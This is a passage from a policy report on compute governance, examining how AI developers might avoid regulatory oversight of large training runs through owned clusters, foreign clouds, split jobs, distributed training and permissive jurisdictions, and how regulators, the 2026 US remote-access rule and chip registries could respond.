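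Sales records also help, because the manufacturer knows the first buyer of each chip. Epoch AI combines sales estimates with company accounts, capital spending, analysts' research and its own studies of the largest data centres. These methods work well for finding companies that own hundreds of thousands of chips, but they are much less precise about a single cluster. The confidence interval for Google's own-design chips alone runs from 3.1 million to 4.5 million H100-equivalents, a difference equal to 56 clusters of 25,000.

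Everyone other than the five big American companies and China holds just under a quarter of the world's AI computing power, or nearly 5 million H100-equivalents. The example cluster would be half a percent of that. A listed company would probably have to mention a purchase of this size in its accounts, but a private one could keep it secret. Chips also change hands after the first sale, and even the manufacturer can lose track of them, as Nvidia did for a time with some of Megaspeed's.

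A regulator that knew a cluster's address and number of chips would still not know what the chips were being used for. Power bills and satellite images don't show whether a cluster is training a new model or serving users of an old one, or who the work is for. The regulator could calculate the largest possible training run from the number of chips and the date they started work, but could not tell whether it took place.

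When a developer moves training to its own cluster, the regulator therefore loses information about the training but often still knows about the site. That knowledge is useful if the law lets officials demand records from owners of large clusters, because they would know whom to ask. For the very largest sites, which need hundreds of megawatts, officials could send the demand before the building was finished. They might never learn about a cluster of 25,000 chips in a leased hall.

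### Customers who choose a foreign provider

Signing a contract with a foreign cloud is easier than building a cluster, so American companies worry more about customers switching clouds. The objection is that if only the United States imposed a check, its providers would lose business and the government would get no information about the customers who left. Egan and Heim share this worry and add that losing these customers could, over time, weaken American leadership in computing and AI.

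Foreign governments might encourage customers to move away from American clouds. Allison and Triolo describe a report to President Macron in which French AI experts warned that the American plans threatened privacy and trade secrets. Some European officials already wanted to reduce their dependence on American clouds, and a rule that sent European developers' training plans to Washington would strengthen their case for favouring domestic companies. A customer with nothing to hide might then move because its own government had made the American service less attractive.

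The usual reply is that customers would have few other providers to move to. In 2024, Amazon, Microsoft and Google had about two thirds of the world market for rented computing infrastructure. The rule would affect only the few customers large enough to reach the threshold, whom small foreign providers are least able to serve. The United States could also threaten to withhold chips from foreign providers that did not adopt similar checks, although Egan and Heim would rather persuade allies than threaten them.

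This reply is convincing for a developer that needs a million chips, but less so for one that needs 25,000. The nearly 5 million H100-equivalents outside the five big companies and China would make up almost 200 clusters of that size. Much of that capacity belongs to other American companies or already has users, but a developer needs only one cluster. Megaspeed, which few people had heard of, imported more than five times as many chips as such a cluster needs.

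Allison and Triolo suggest a design that would give developers less reason to switch cloud providers. Developers would report to their own governments, which would exchange selected information under agreed rules. Cloud companies would only confirm that a customer had filed its report. A French developer would report its plans to the French government whichever provider it used, so it would gain nothing by leaving an American one. Allison and Triolo also thought complaints from industry and allies were unlikely to stop the American rule. Whatever the reason, the rule was still only a proposal almost a year later.

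### Splitting a run to stay in the cloud

A developer that wants to avoid a check without leaving the cloud could try compute structuring. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) describes three ways to do this. The developer could run a series of short jobs, each continuing from the partly trained model from the last. It could run several jobs at once under different accounts and combine their results as they run. Or it could disguise training as something else, such as a weather simulation.

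Their method relies on five assumptions:

- Fewer than ten cloud providers can train the most advanced models.
- Providers can record each job's size, speed and network traffic without reading the customer's code or data.
- Providers verify who their customers are.
- They share information about large jobs with each other or with a regulator.
- A developer wants its model within about 18 months.

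The method then applies two algorithms. The first sorts individual jobs by total operations, operations per second, and the speed of the connections between machines. A job that exceeds the limits on all three counts as training, and a job that exceeds any one of them counts as possible training. Seferis and Fist suggest setting the limit on total operations well below the legal threshold, at 10²⁴ for a threshold of 10²⁶, so that the method still detects a training run split into 100 pieces.

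The second algorithm adds up all of one customer's suspicious jobs. It combines jobs that ran one after another, and jobs that ran at the same time while exchanging a lot of data. If the total exceeds the legal threshold, or the combined speed is high enough to reach it within three or four years, the customer goes forward for inspection.

Splitting a run into short jobs does not evade this method. For example, a hundredth of a 10²⁶-operation run takes about 28 hours on 25,000 H100s. Each job would exceed the speed limit, and together the jobs would add up to the full run. Disguises are also limited, because a developer can add fake activity to a training job but can't remove the operations that training needs.

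Seferis and Fist reached these results by argument, without running the algorithms on real or simulated cloud records, and they acknowledge that public datasets of cloud jobs do not represent the largest training runs. The rate of false alarms is therefore unknown and could be high. To stop anyone reaching 10²⁶ operations within three years, the speed limit would have to equal about 2,600 H100s running at 40 percent of their peak. A company renting that many would spend about $57 million a year at the price used above, and the algorithm would flag it for inspection even if it used the chips only to run a chatbot. Seferis and Fist think some unnecessary inspections are acceptable because so few companies can afford large-scale training. That argument is weaker now that more companies rent thousands of chips.

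Shell companies are a more serious problem because the second algorithm examines one customer at a time. Suppose a developer sets up ten companies that each rent 2,500 chips for four months. Each company stays just below the speed limit and uses a tenth of the legal threshold, so none is selected for inspection. To detect the scheme, the provider has to discover that the companies have the same owner or notice that they are exchanging data. Detecting structuring therefore depends on the quality of the identity check, and banks' experience with shell companies is not encouraging.

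If the ten companies used ten providers, the providers would also have to compare records. Egan and Heim warn that American antitrust law may restrict competitors from sharing this information, although US authorities have accepted similar sharing of information about cyber threats. One technical solution is private set intersection, which lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists.

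The data exchange is harder to hide. In ordinary training, machines share updates about as large as the model itself after every step. For a model with 500 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, each update is a terabyte, which adds up to 100,000 terabytes over 100,000 steps. Researchers have trained small models with about 500 times less communication. The same reduction would leave 200 terabytes over four months, or less than two a day for each account. Many large cloud customers move that much data for other reasons, but Seferis and Fist expect the regular timing to expose the developer, because normal training doesn't require exchanging data with the outside world.

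A patient developer could also stay below the speed limit and take more than three years to train a model. Seferis and Fist regard this as safe enough because the best models will be better by then. They also cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, the same model would need a twenty-seventh as much after three years, and the developer could train it openly below the threshold if the threshold hadn't been lowered. If today's best models are dangerous, the speed limit only postpones the danger from a copy by three years.

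Together, these measures would make the cheap way to avoid a customer check unreliable and push anyone determined to hide towards more expensive ones. The exception is training that needs almost no communication, such as training several specialised parts of a model separately and joining them at the end. Researchers had tried this only at small scale, and Seferis and Fist accept that their method would fail if it worked for the most advanced models. Regulators might then need chips that can prove what they have computed, which the two researchers cite as two to four years from being ready.

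## Distributed training over ordinary internet links

In distributed training, machines at several sites train the same model and exchange updates over a network. A developer that leaves the cloud could, in principle, use this method to spread a large training run over many small sites that nobody monitors. Until a few years ago this was impractical, because ordinary internet connections are far too slow for the standard training method.

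### Why training needs fast links

After every training step, the groups of chips must combine their changes to the model's parameters (its numerical settings). A step can take less than a second in a data centre, as Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues explain in *Agora* (2026). Chips in the same server exchange hundreds of gigabytes a second, and servers in the same building exchange tens of gigabytes a second. A typical contributor to an internet project has a connection of a few hundred megabits a second, roughly a thousand times slower than the links between servers.

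Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that the standard method would take about 5,000 years to train a model with 671 billion parameters, the size of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, over a home connection that uploads 60 megabits a second. Each update would take about eight days to exchange, and training takes some 235,000 updates.

Breakdowns are another problem. Meta trained one of its Llama 3 models on 16,384 H100s and recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Because every chip waits for all the others, a single failure can stop the whole run. A company can swap in a spare machine within its own data centre, but it can't stop a stranger from switching off a computer at home.

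### Training with fewer exchanges

Developers can get around slow links by exchanging updates less often. The best-known way of doing so is DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), which researchers introduced in 2023. It works in rounds:

1. Every site starts with an identical copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own share of the data for a set number of steps, without contacting the others.
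3. Each site works out how far every parameter has moved since the start of the round, and sends those changes.
4. The sites average the changes, apply the result to the shared model and begin the next round from there.

Suppose a parameter starts a round at 5.0, and one site moves it to 5.4 while another moves it to 5.2. The average change is +0.3, so both sites continue from 5.3. According to Google DeepMind's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), the model is much better if this update also includes some of the change from earlier rounds.

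With 100 steps in a round, the sites send a hundredth as much data. For example, an update for a model with 10 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, comes to 20 gigabytes. A connection of 500 megabits a second needs 320 seconds to send it. If a training step takes 10 seconds, the chips divide their time as follows:

| Steps in a round | Computing | Sending | Share of time spent computing |
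|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 seconds | 320 seconds | 3% |
| 100 | 1,000 seconds | 320 seconds | 76% |
| 500 | 5,000 seconds | 320 seconds | 94% |
| 100, with updates compressed to a tenth of their size | 1,000 seconds | 32 seconds | 97% |

Real runs have achieved similar figures. INTELLECT-1's machines worked for 38 minutes and then exchanged updates for 8.3 minutes, so they were computing 82 percent of the time. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run for a model seven times larger, in which machines computed for 20 minutes and exchanged updates for 70 seconds, so they were computing 94.5 percent of the time. They exchanged updates every 30 steps and compressed each one by a factor of more than 146, which together cut the data sent by a factor of over 4,000 compared with sending a full update after every step.

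### What is lost

Besides losing time to waiting, distributed training can lose progress because the sites' copies of the model drift apart while they are out of contact. The average of several good copies can be worse than any one of them. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, compares training to walking downhill, where lower ground means a better model. If two copies descend parallel valleys with a hill between them, their average may be on top of the hill.

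Drift gets worse as more sites join. Epoch AI estimates from published experiments that training across eight sites instead of one takes 1.5 times as much computing power to produce an equally good model. If every further eightfold increase in sites multiplied the requirement by 1.5 again, 10,000 sites would need about six times as much as one. Epoch AI calls this extrapolation naive, and the penalty seems to be smaller for larger models. Researchers are also trying to reduce the penalty. *SPICE* (2026), for example, introduces a method in which each machine sends fewer numbers to more of the others, which limits the loss of quality as the number of copies grows.

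Splitting training across only a few well-connected sites can have a negligible effect on a model's performance. Google trained a model with 12 billion parameters across four American regions, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the model did as well on standard tests as one trained in a single data centre.

### Companies linking their own data centres

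The largest distributed training runs are carried out by companies that need more computing power than a single site can provide. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* reports that by 2025 OpenAI had trained GPT-4.5 and Google had trained Gemini 1.5 across several data centres. Neither company has published how far apart those data centres were.

The usual reason to spread training across sites is electricity. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* notes that five gigawatts is hard to supply in one place but easier to find across several counties or states. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* outlines a 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, but expects developers to build multi-gigawatt data centres first. Shilov (2026) reports, in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI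 clusters*, that by November 2026 limits on power and cooling were pushing clusters of more than 100,000 chips beyond single buildings. Smaller customers can now buy multi-site clusters too. Lagonsin (2026), in *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster*, describes a service that joins two data centres 83 kilometres apart over dedicated optical fibre, and presents it as a response to shortages of power, land and building permits.

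Google also wants protection against chip failures. Its researchers simulated a run on 2.4 million chips, each failing about once a year. With all the chips working in step, the cluster did useful work 40 percent of the time. Dividing the chips into 16 groups that did not wait for one another raised that share to 86 percent.

These companies would link their data centres even if no government monitored computing power, and the sites are as large and visible as before, so none of this is displacement caused by oversight. A compute threshold based on a model's total training operations covers a training run split across sites, wherever the chips are, but a rule applied to each site separately could fail to cover it.

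### Volunteers pooling their hardware

Several start-ups organise training runs on machines that people contribute over the internet, sometimes for payment in cryptocurrency. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* uses the word "decentralised" only for these projects, and estimates that the main start-ups had raised about $145 million by mid-2025. The start-ups aim to give more people a share in AI and to offset the dominance of the largest companies.

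Their runs are still small. A common rule of thumb puts the operations needed to train a model at six times its parameters multiplied by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in its training data:

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Approximate FLOP | Who could contribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Approved participants |
| Consilience, first run (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | Approved participants |
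| Covenant-72B (March 2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | Anyone |
| Pluralis-8B (July 2026) | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 2.6 × 10²² | Anyone |

Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5, which Rahman cites, is 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 140 times the figure for Covenant-72B. The gap is wider for the largest models, and in December 2025 Epoch AI estimated it at about 1,000 times for xAI's Grok 4.

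At least 70 participants helped train Covenant-72B, but no more than 20 contributed to any one round. Most supplied eight Nvidia B200 chips each, so the network had about 160 chips at a time, with the computing power of perhaps 400 H100s. The model scored 67.1 percent on a widely used test of general knowledge, against 65.6 percent for Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a data centre in 2023 on almost twice as much text. Lidin and colleagues admit that the comparison is not fully controlled. Covenant-72B had newer training data, which may have hidden some of the loss in quality from training over the internet.

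Pluralis-8B is smaller but was trained mostly on consumer graphics cards. Over 40 days, 330 machines took part, joining 669 times and leaving 607 times. Each participant stored only some of the model's layers. Avraham and colleagues report that the network processed 63 percent as much text per unit of computing power as a cluster of H100s in a data centre would have.

The growth of these networks is not displacement, because nobody in these runs was avoiding oversight. The organisers published their methods and invited strangers to join, and even Covenant-72B used only about 1/20 of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations and 1/200 of the former American threshold of 10²⁶.

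### Whether volunteer runs will catch up

Epoch AI found that the computing power used in the largest decentralised training runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold a year for the largest runs overall. At those rates the gap shrinks by a factor of four each year, and Epoch AI calculates that it would close in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that decentralised projects can sustain that growth for that long, because they would have to attract enormous amounts of hardware.

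Two earlier projects suggest how much computing power or money distributed training might attract. Folding@home, in which volunteers donated computing time to simulate proteins, could at its peak speed have performed 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, about a third of the estimated total for training GPT-5. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* cautions that simulating proteins is very different from training AI, so the figure gives only a rough idea of scale. The Bitcoin network is far larger, with equipment worth about $30 billion, enough to pay for a data centre that could train a model with 3 × 10²⁷ operations. But Bitcoin's machines cannot train AI models, so the comparison only indicates how much people might spend if the rewards were high enough.

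Growth since 2024 has been slower than the projection assumes. Covenant-72B used about eight times as much computation as INTELLECT-1, and no larger run seems to have followed it. An eightfold increase in two years is less than threefold a year, and at that rate volunteers would fall further behind the leading companies. There have been so few projects, however, that one success could change the trend. *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026), from the blockchain company BlockEden.xyz, describes plans for a model about 14 times the size of Covenant-72B on the same network, but no completed run appears to have been published. The company behind INTELLECT-1 trained its later INTELLECT-3 in a conventional central cluster.

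### Splitting hardware to stay below a limit

Distributed training counts as displacement only if a developer splits its hardware across several sites because a rule applies to large ones, and would otherwise have trained in one place. There is no confirmed case of this.

Rahman modelled the cost of distributed training over ordinary internet connections and found that a run of 10²⁵ operations would cost about three times as much as in a single cluster, with the cost rising steeply for larger runs. That is a premium of 200 percent, compared with the 25 percent that Russian importers paid for Western brands and the 50 to 100 percent that smuggled chips could fetch in China. A run of this size in a single cluster needs about 2,500 H100s for four months. At the $20,000 a chip assumed earlier for an owned cluster, the chips would cost $50 million, and tripling the hardware would add $100 million.

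A simple identity check is unlikely to push developers to distributed training, because no company would pay $100 million to avoid $1 million of paperwork. A ban is different because a developer that wanted to train a banned model would have no legal alternative. Distributed training is therefore a more serious problem for proposals to ban large training runs than for rules that only require providers to know their customers.

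The main uncertainty is that the model extrapolates far beyond anything developers have tried. Covenant-72B, the largest run available to test it against, used a twentieth of 10²⁵ operations, or less than a hundredth of 10²⁶. Rahman considers the assumptions about larger scales mostly pessimistic, and better methods could reduce the cost. For example, Covenant-72B's organisers compressed their updates about nine times as much as the model's original assumption, with almost no loss of quality. But drift between copies is the largest source of inefficiency in most of the modelled runs, and nobody has measured it when training a large AI model across hundreds of sites.

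### Which controls still work

Rules that rely on finding large buildings or fast networks become less reliable as developers need such facilities less. For example, the American executive order of 2023, since revoked, defined a reportable cluster partly by connections faster than 100 gigabits a second. Ansari reports that software can recognise AI training from a data centre's power use and network traffic with 95 percent accuracy, but it does worse when a developer divides the work among several providers. Less frequent data exchanges between sites also weaken the traffic patterns that could reveal when a developer is splitting work to avoid oversight.

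Regulators also cannot enforce a training threshold by monitoring data centres if volunteers can exceed it without one. Volunteers can currently manage runs of about 5 × 10²³ operations, far below the thresholds in force. But one proposed treaty that Rahman discusses would ban training above 10²⁴ operations, only twice the number used to train Covenant-72B. If volunteer runs keep growing, this method will stop working for the lowest thresholds first.

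Stopping a run may become harder too. In a fully peer-to-peer network, the remaining machines would reorganise whenever one dropped out, so officials would have no single operator they could order to stop. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* found that no project had built such a network by mid-2025. The two large runs of 2026 still had centralised components. Covenant-72B's participants exchanged their updates through storage run by Cloudflare, an American internet company. Pluralis-8B used a single program to admit new machines, and its organisers hosted the services that saved copies of the model.

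The later stages of training are easier to distribute. Developers now improve an already trained model by having it attempt many problems and reinforcing the answers that work. Most of the computation goes into generating the attempts, which separate machines can do using a slightly outdated copy of the model. INTELLECT-2 combined the output of more than 800 machines this way, although later tests raised doubts about whether it was any better than the model it started from. A threshold that counts only the first stage of training would miss this work.

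Low-communication methods weaken export controls much less. They change where the chips can be, but *Distributed and Decentralised Training* stresses that they do not reduce the number of chips a developer needs. Large companies can adopt any improvement in these methods too, so having more chips remains an advantage. The paper suggests that export rules should focus more on the speed of a chip's memory and on the equipment that links chips within a server, since a developer using slow connections between sites still relies on fast ones inside each site.

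### Registering chips

Because distributed training is inefficient, it is useful for governments to track chips as well as data centres. A chip registry would record who owns each advanced chip and where it is, starting from the manufacturer's first sale. A developer who splits a cluster among many small sites makes each site harder to notice, but needs more chips in total, and those chips would appear in the registry.

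Suppose a country has 200,000 advanced chips, and its registry normally fails to account for 2 percent of them, or 4,000, because of late paperwork, breakages and resales. The 2,500 chips needed for a training run of 10²⁵ operations at a single site could go missing without looking unusual. If distributing the run across sites triples the requirement to 7,500 chips, the number unaccounted for will rise to 11,500, almost three times the normal level, and officials will have a reason to investigate.

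More sites also mean more landlords, technicians and suppliers who might report something. If each site independently has a 2 percent chance of coming to officials' attention in a year, the chance that at least one does is 18 percent with ten sites and 87 percent with 100. Rahman recommends protecting whistleblowers and examining company accounts as well as tracking chips. Rahman also wants owners to register clusters above a threshold of computing power or memory, because memory determines how large a model a site can hold.

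A registry would cover chips that a developer owns, including those in leased halls, which a check on cloud customers misses. But it would start with a large gap, because companies have already sold millions of chips and smugglers have moved some of them. Chips that measure their own use would provide better evidence, but Ansari cites an estimate that, once developed, they would take another four years to come into wide use.

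A developer who could not get data-centre chips might also turn to consumer graphics cards, much as methamphetamine producers turned to cold medicine. No government is likely to register every gaming computer, but training this way would be hard to hide because it would take so many cards. At the rate Pluralis-8B's contributors worked, a run of 10²⁵ operations in 40 days would need almost 130,000 contributors, and more if the larger network were less efficient. A project could not recruit that many strangers in secret, and a company that bought the cards itself would have to place orders large enough for sellers to notice.

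## Training in permissive jurisdictions

A developer could look for one country with little oversight to host all of its hardware, instead of scattering it. Some developers would do this because they cannot otherwise get the chips they want, as Chinese companies did after 2022. Others can lawfully train where they are and would move only to save money or trouble. The US government has already issued a new rule in response to the first group. For the second group, the best evidence comes from climate policy, because economists have measured whether factories leave countries that charge them for emissions.

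### The American rule on remote access

For years the US government did not treat renting out a chip as exporting it. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this position to 2009, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, advised that cloud computing fell outside its regulations. Renting was therefore an obvious choice for Chinese companies that could no longer buy the best chips. Tan's Carnegie Endowment article *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (2026) reports that customers in Southeast Asia, many of them Chinese, had reserved computing power for five to seven years ahead.

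BIS changed its position with an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions, so the government was responding to displacement that its earlier controls had caused.

The main requirement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), is that anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to certain companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP).

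TPP is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is roughly 15,800, and 12 million TPP is about 760 H100s. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of around 36,000, so about 330 of them reach the limit. Both of the rentals that Tan describes were far above it:

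| Cluster | Chips | Multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| INF Tech, in Indonesia | 2,300 Blackwell | About 7 |
| The example run of 10²⁶ operations | 25,000 H100s | About 33 |
| Tencent, from a Japanese cloud company | 15,000 B200s | About 45 |

A customer using 760 H100s for a year at 40 percent of their peak speed could perform just under 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold. Reaching the former American threshold would take more than ten years. Under the limit, a customer could therefore train modest models or adapt existing ones, but not train one of the largest.

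The rule is hard to avoid by moving again. It applies worldwide, so a Chinese company gains nothing by leaving Malaysia for Japan. A subsidiary in Singapore counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is. The rule also covers later changes of use, so an operator cannot import chips for local customers and then rent them to Chinese ones. The limit applies to linked data centres as a group, which Morrison Foerster describes as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole.

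Data centres that already served these customers have 90 days, until about 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that carry on without one will "face future export restrictions". This is a serious threat to an operator that needs more Nvidia chips next year, but a weaker one to an operator that already has all the chips it wants.

BIS now also requires exporters to get a licence to ship advanced chips to five countries that it considers likely transit points for smuggled chips: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the sales. These reports are due monthly, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The government will therefore learn about chips that American companies install in these countries.

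Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are also exempt from the rule. This matters to companies like ByteDance, which uses such systems to choose videos for TikTok users. The exemption also gives customers an incentive to describe other training as recommendation work, and a data centre that doesn't inspect its customers' code might not notice the false description.

### Ways around the limit

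The rule in effect makes foreign data centres check their customers, because an operator can only comply if it knows who its customers are and who owns them. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) describes a requirement to identify end users. Six months before the rule, Tan warned that customers could evade such checks by using shell companies, or hide the size of a training run by spreading it over several clusters.

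A Chinese developer could rent just under 760 H100s from each of many unconnected operators and use distributed training to train one model on them, but this would be expensive. Matching 25,000 H100s would take 33 sites if no efficiency were lost. However, Epoch AI roughly estimates that every eightfold increase in the number of sites multiplies the computing power needed by 1.5. The extra chips need extra sites, which lower efficiency again, so the developer would end up needing about 77 sites and 58,000 chips. It would pay for 2.3 times as many chips and would have to deceive 77 operators or find ones that asked no questions.

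It is unclear whether these sites would count as linked, since the customer would connect them, not the operators. The licence requirement also depends on what the supplier knows, and an operator that sees only its own 760 chips may believe it is below the limit. This is compute structuring across data centres instead of accounts, and again the government could detect it only by combining records from many companies.

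Foreign governments could also decline to cooperate. According to Stan, BIS is threatening import restrictions and new licence requirements against countries that tolerate evasion, much as the United States threatened foreign banks with secondary sanctions over Russia. Some tax havens joined the reporting standard but barely enforced it, which shows that formal agreement does not guarantee enforcement.

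### The first weeks

The rule had been in force for just over two weeks by early December 2026, so nobody can calculate its displacement rate. But news reports describe what some companies were planning.

Moonshot AI gave up a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia in the week of the announcement, according to The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. The company usually releases a major model every six months. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), it expects to take a year or more between major models if it loses all overseas access.

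The largest Chinese companies are turning to domestic chips. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan ($4.2 billion) on Nvidia chips in 2027 and may move as much as half of its budget for Nvidia hardware and rentals to Chinese suppliers, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026). Alibaba and ByteDance are making similar changes. None of the three companies had settled on an amount, because they were waiting to see how strictly Washington would enforce the rule.

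These budgets could easily lead readers to overestimate displacement. Chinese chipmakers already cannot meet demand, and the new rule also makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign factories. If Tencent spends an extra 15 billion yuan on Huawei chips and Huawei cannot make any more of them, Tencent would be replacing its rented Nvidia chips with chips that other Chinese companies would have bought, so China as a whole would have replaced none of the rented chips. People in the industry expected total AI investment by Chinese cloud companies to slow, which suggests that they did not expect full replacement.

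Most of these reports rely on unnamed sources, and the companies have a reason to stress the damage because BIS is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027. Tencent's president said the rule "sets everyone back in China". Alibaba said it was still assessing the effects but warned that some of its data-centre plans abroad might suffer (Chan Ho-him, 2026, *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*).

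In Malaysia, where much of the renting took place, lenders reacted before the rule existed. Bankers told Teoh (2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling*) that about half of all financing deals for planned data centres had stalled by 13 November. Malaysia was then helping to investigate chip smuggling and expected new American controls. A study that measured responses only from 19 November onward would miss this reaction.

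*'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026) quotes a former manager of a Malaysian project as saying that up to half of the data-centre capacity already signed for in Southeast Asia "may not happen". The former manager said operators had been reserving large amounts of electricity to lock in the price, and were prepared to pay a penalty if they didn't use it. Some of that capacity might therefore never have been built even without the rule.

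The Malaysian government has mostly cooperated so far. Its trade minister told data-centre operators to follow the American rule, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). After Washington blacklisted Megaspeed and six related firms on 24 November, Malaysia instructed operators not to host or serve them. But The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim accepted the rule only for American firms and rejected limits on investors from other countries. Malaysia cannot supply those investors with new Nvidia chips against Washington's wishes. Its position matters more for chips already in the country and any that Chinese companies bring in themselves.

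None of the reports shows Chinese companies moving to new foreign hosts or to many small sites. Such moves would be surprising, because existing data centres can continue until February.

### Renting inside the United States

Tan argues that closing off only foreign rentals would encourage Chinese companies to rent from data centres in the United States. Such rentals were legal when Tan wrote in May 2026, and the November rule does not seem to have changed that. The licence requirement applies when someone exports a chip or transfers it within a foreign country. Nvidia's sale of a chip to a data centre in Virginia is neither, even if the buyer is the American subsidiary of a foreign company. The Remote Access Security Act, which is still before the Senate, would cover rentals both abroad and in the United States.

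A data centre in Johor now has to find out whether its large customers are Chinese, while one in Virginia still has no general duty to do so, because the US Commerce Department never finished its rule on cloud customer checks. The United States may therefore be more permissive than Malaysia for a Chinese developer looking for a data centre.

Chinese companies seem to have preferred Southeast Asia to the United States so far. Tan thinks this is probably because the US government has more legal power to collect intelligence inside its own borders. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government obtain information from American cloud companies about foreigners abroad. A developer that moved from Johor to Virginia would regain access to the chips but lose much of its privacy.

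The same move would defeat an export control but help an official who mainly wanted to know who was training large models. The work would have moved from a foreign data centre to an American one, which could be required to keep records, so coverage would rise even with a displacement rate of 1. If Congress also barred Chinese customers from American clouds, officials would lose this information.

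Tan also suggests that foreign data centre operators might buy Chinese chips, which come without a requirement to check customers. Such checks cost money and drive some customers away. A large-scale switch is unlikely soon because China has few AI chips to export. It becomes more plausible if Chinese production catches up, and the United States would then lose both the operators' business and its influence over their data centres.

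### What carbon prices did to factories

Most developers face no ban, so their choice is closer to the one factories face under a carbon price. Since 2005 the EU Emissions Trading System has required power stations and large industrial plants to hold a permit for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. A cement company could avoid this by making its cement outside Europe. Economists call such a shift carbon leakage and measure it as the rise in emissions elsewhere divided by the fall at home, which is a displacement rate.

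Before there was much data, economists predicted carbon leakage with models of the world economy. *Would border carbon adjustments prevent carbon leakage and heavy industry competitiveness losses?* (Branger and Quirion, 2014) combined 310 estimates from 25 studies. Most were between 5 and 25 percent, and the average was 14 percent. At that average, for every 100 tonnes of emissions that a group of countries cut, emissions elsewhere would rise by about 14 tonnes.

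Studies of actual companies have found less displacement. In *Does Pricing Carbon Mitigate Climate Change?*, Colmer, Martin and colleagues (2024) compared French manufacturers regulated by the EU's carbon trading system with similar ones that escaped regulation because the system covers only plants above a certain size. Regulated companies cut their emissions by 14 to 16 percent, with no detectable loss of economic activity. The study found that they had invested in cleaner production, and it found no evidence that they had outsourced production to unregulated firms or other countries.

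The two kinds of study partly measure different things. When Europe burns less coal and gas, world prices fall, and factories elsewhere burn more. In many models, this effect accounts for a good deal of leakage, even though no factory has moved. It would not appear in the records of French manufacturers. Similarly, if Chinese companies give up their server racks in Johor, the owner will offer them to someone else, probably for less, and other developers will train more there.

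The cost to companies was also lower than in many models. Permit prices stayed mostly below €30 a tonne between 2005 and 2012, the years the French study covers, and at times fell close to zero. Manufacturers received most of their permits free. Suppose a tonne of cement sells for €80 and its production releases 0.7 tonnes of carbon dioxide. With permits at €20, the producer would owe €14, or 17.5 percent of the price, but a producer with free permits for nearly all its emissions would pay very little. A producer that closed its plant would also generally lose its free permits. These companies had little reason to leave, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how they would respond to a much higher price.

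Models also often include adjustments that take decades. A company will not abandon a working kiln over a moderate carbon price, but it might build its next one in another country. An eight-year study would capture few such decisions.

An identity check on cloud customers would cost an estimated 0.6 percent of the rental bill for a large training run, even less than the carbon price in this example. If factories didn't move when their costs rose modestly, AI developers probably wouldn't either. But a rule that caused long delays might well lead a developer to look for a country with faster reviews. Renting 25,000 H100s costs $548 million a year, so leaving them idle for three months while officials reviewed an application would waste $137 million.

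### What keeps training where it is

A developer that wants lighter rules still needs chips, and most of them are in the United States and China. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset of about 500 large AI clusters. The United States had around 75 percent of their total computing power, China 15 percent, and all other countries 10 percent. The dataset covers only a fraction of the world's AI chips, so these shares are approximate.

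Given these shares, the risk of relocation depends on which government makes the rule. If a European country imposed strict conditions on training, it could not drive out much, because little of the largest-scale training happens there. Developers that did leave would find ample capacity in the United States. The same conditions in the United States would affect far more training, but developers would have far fewer places to go.

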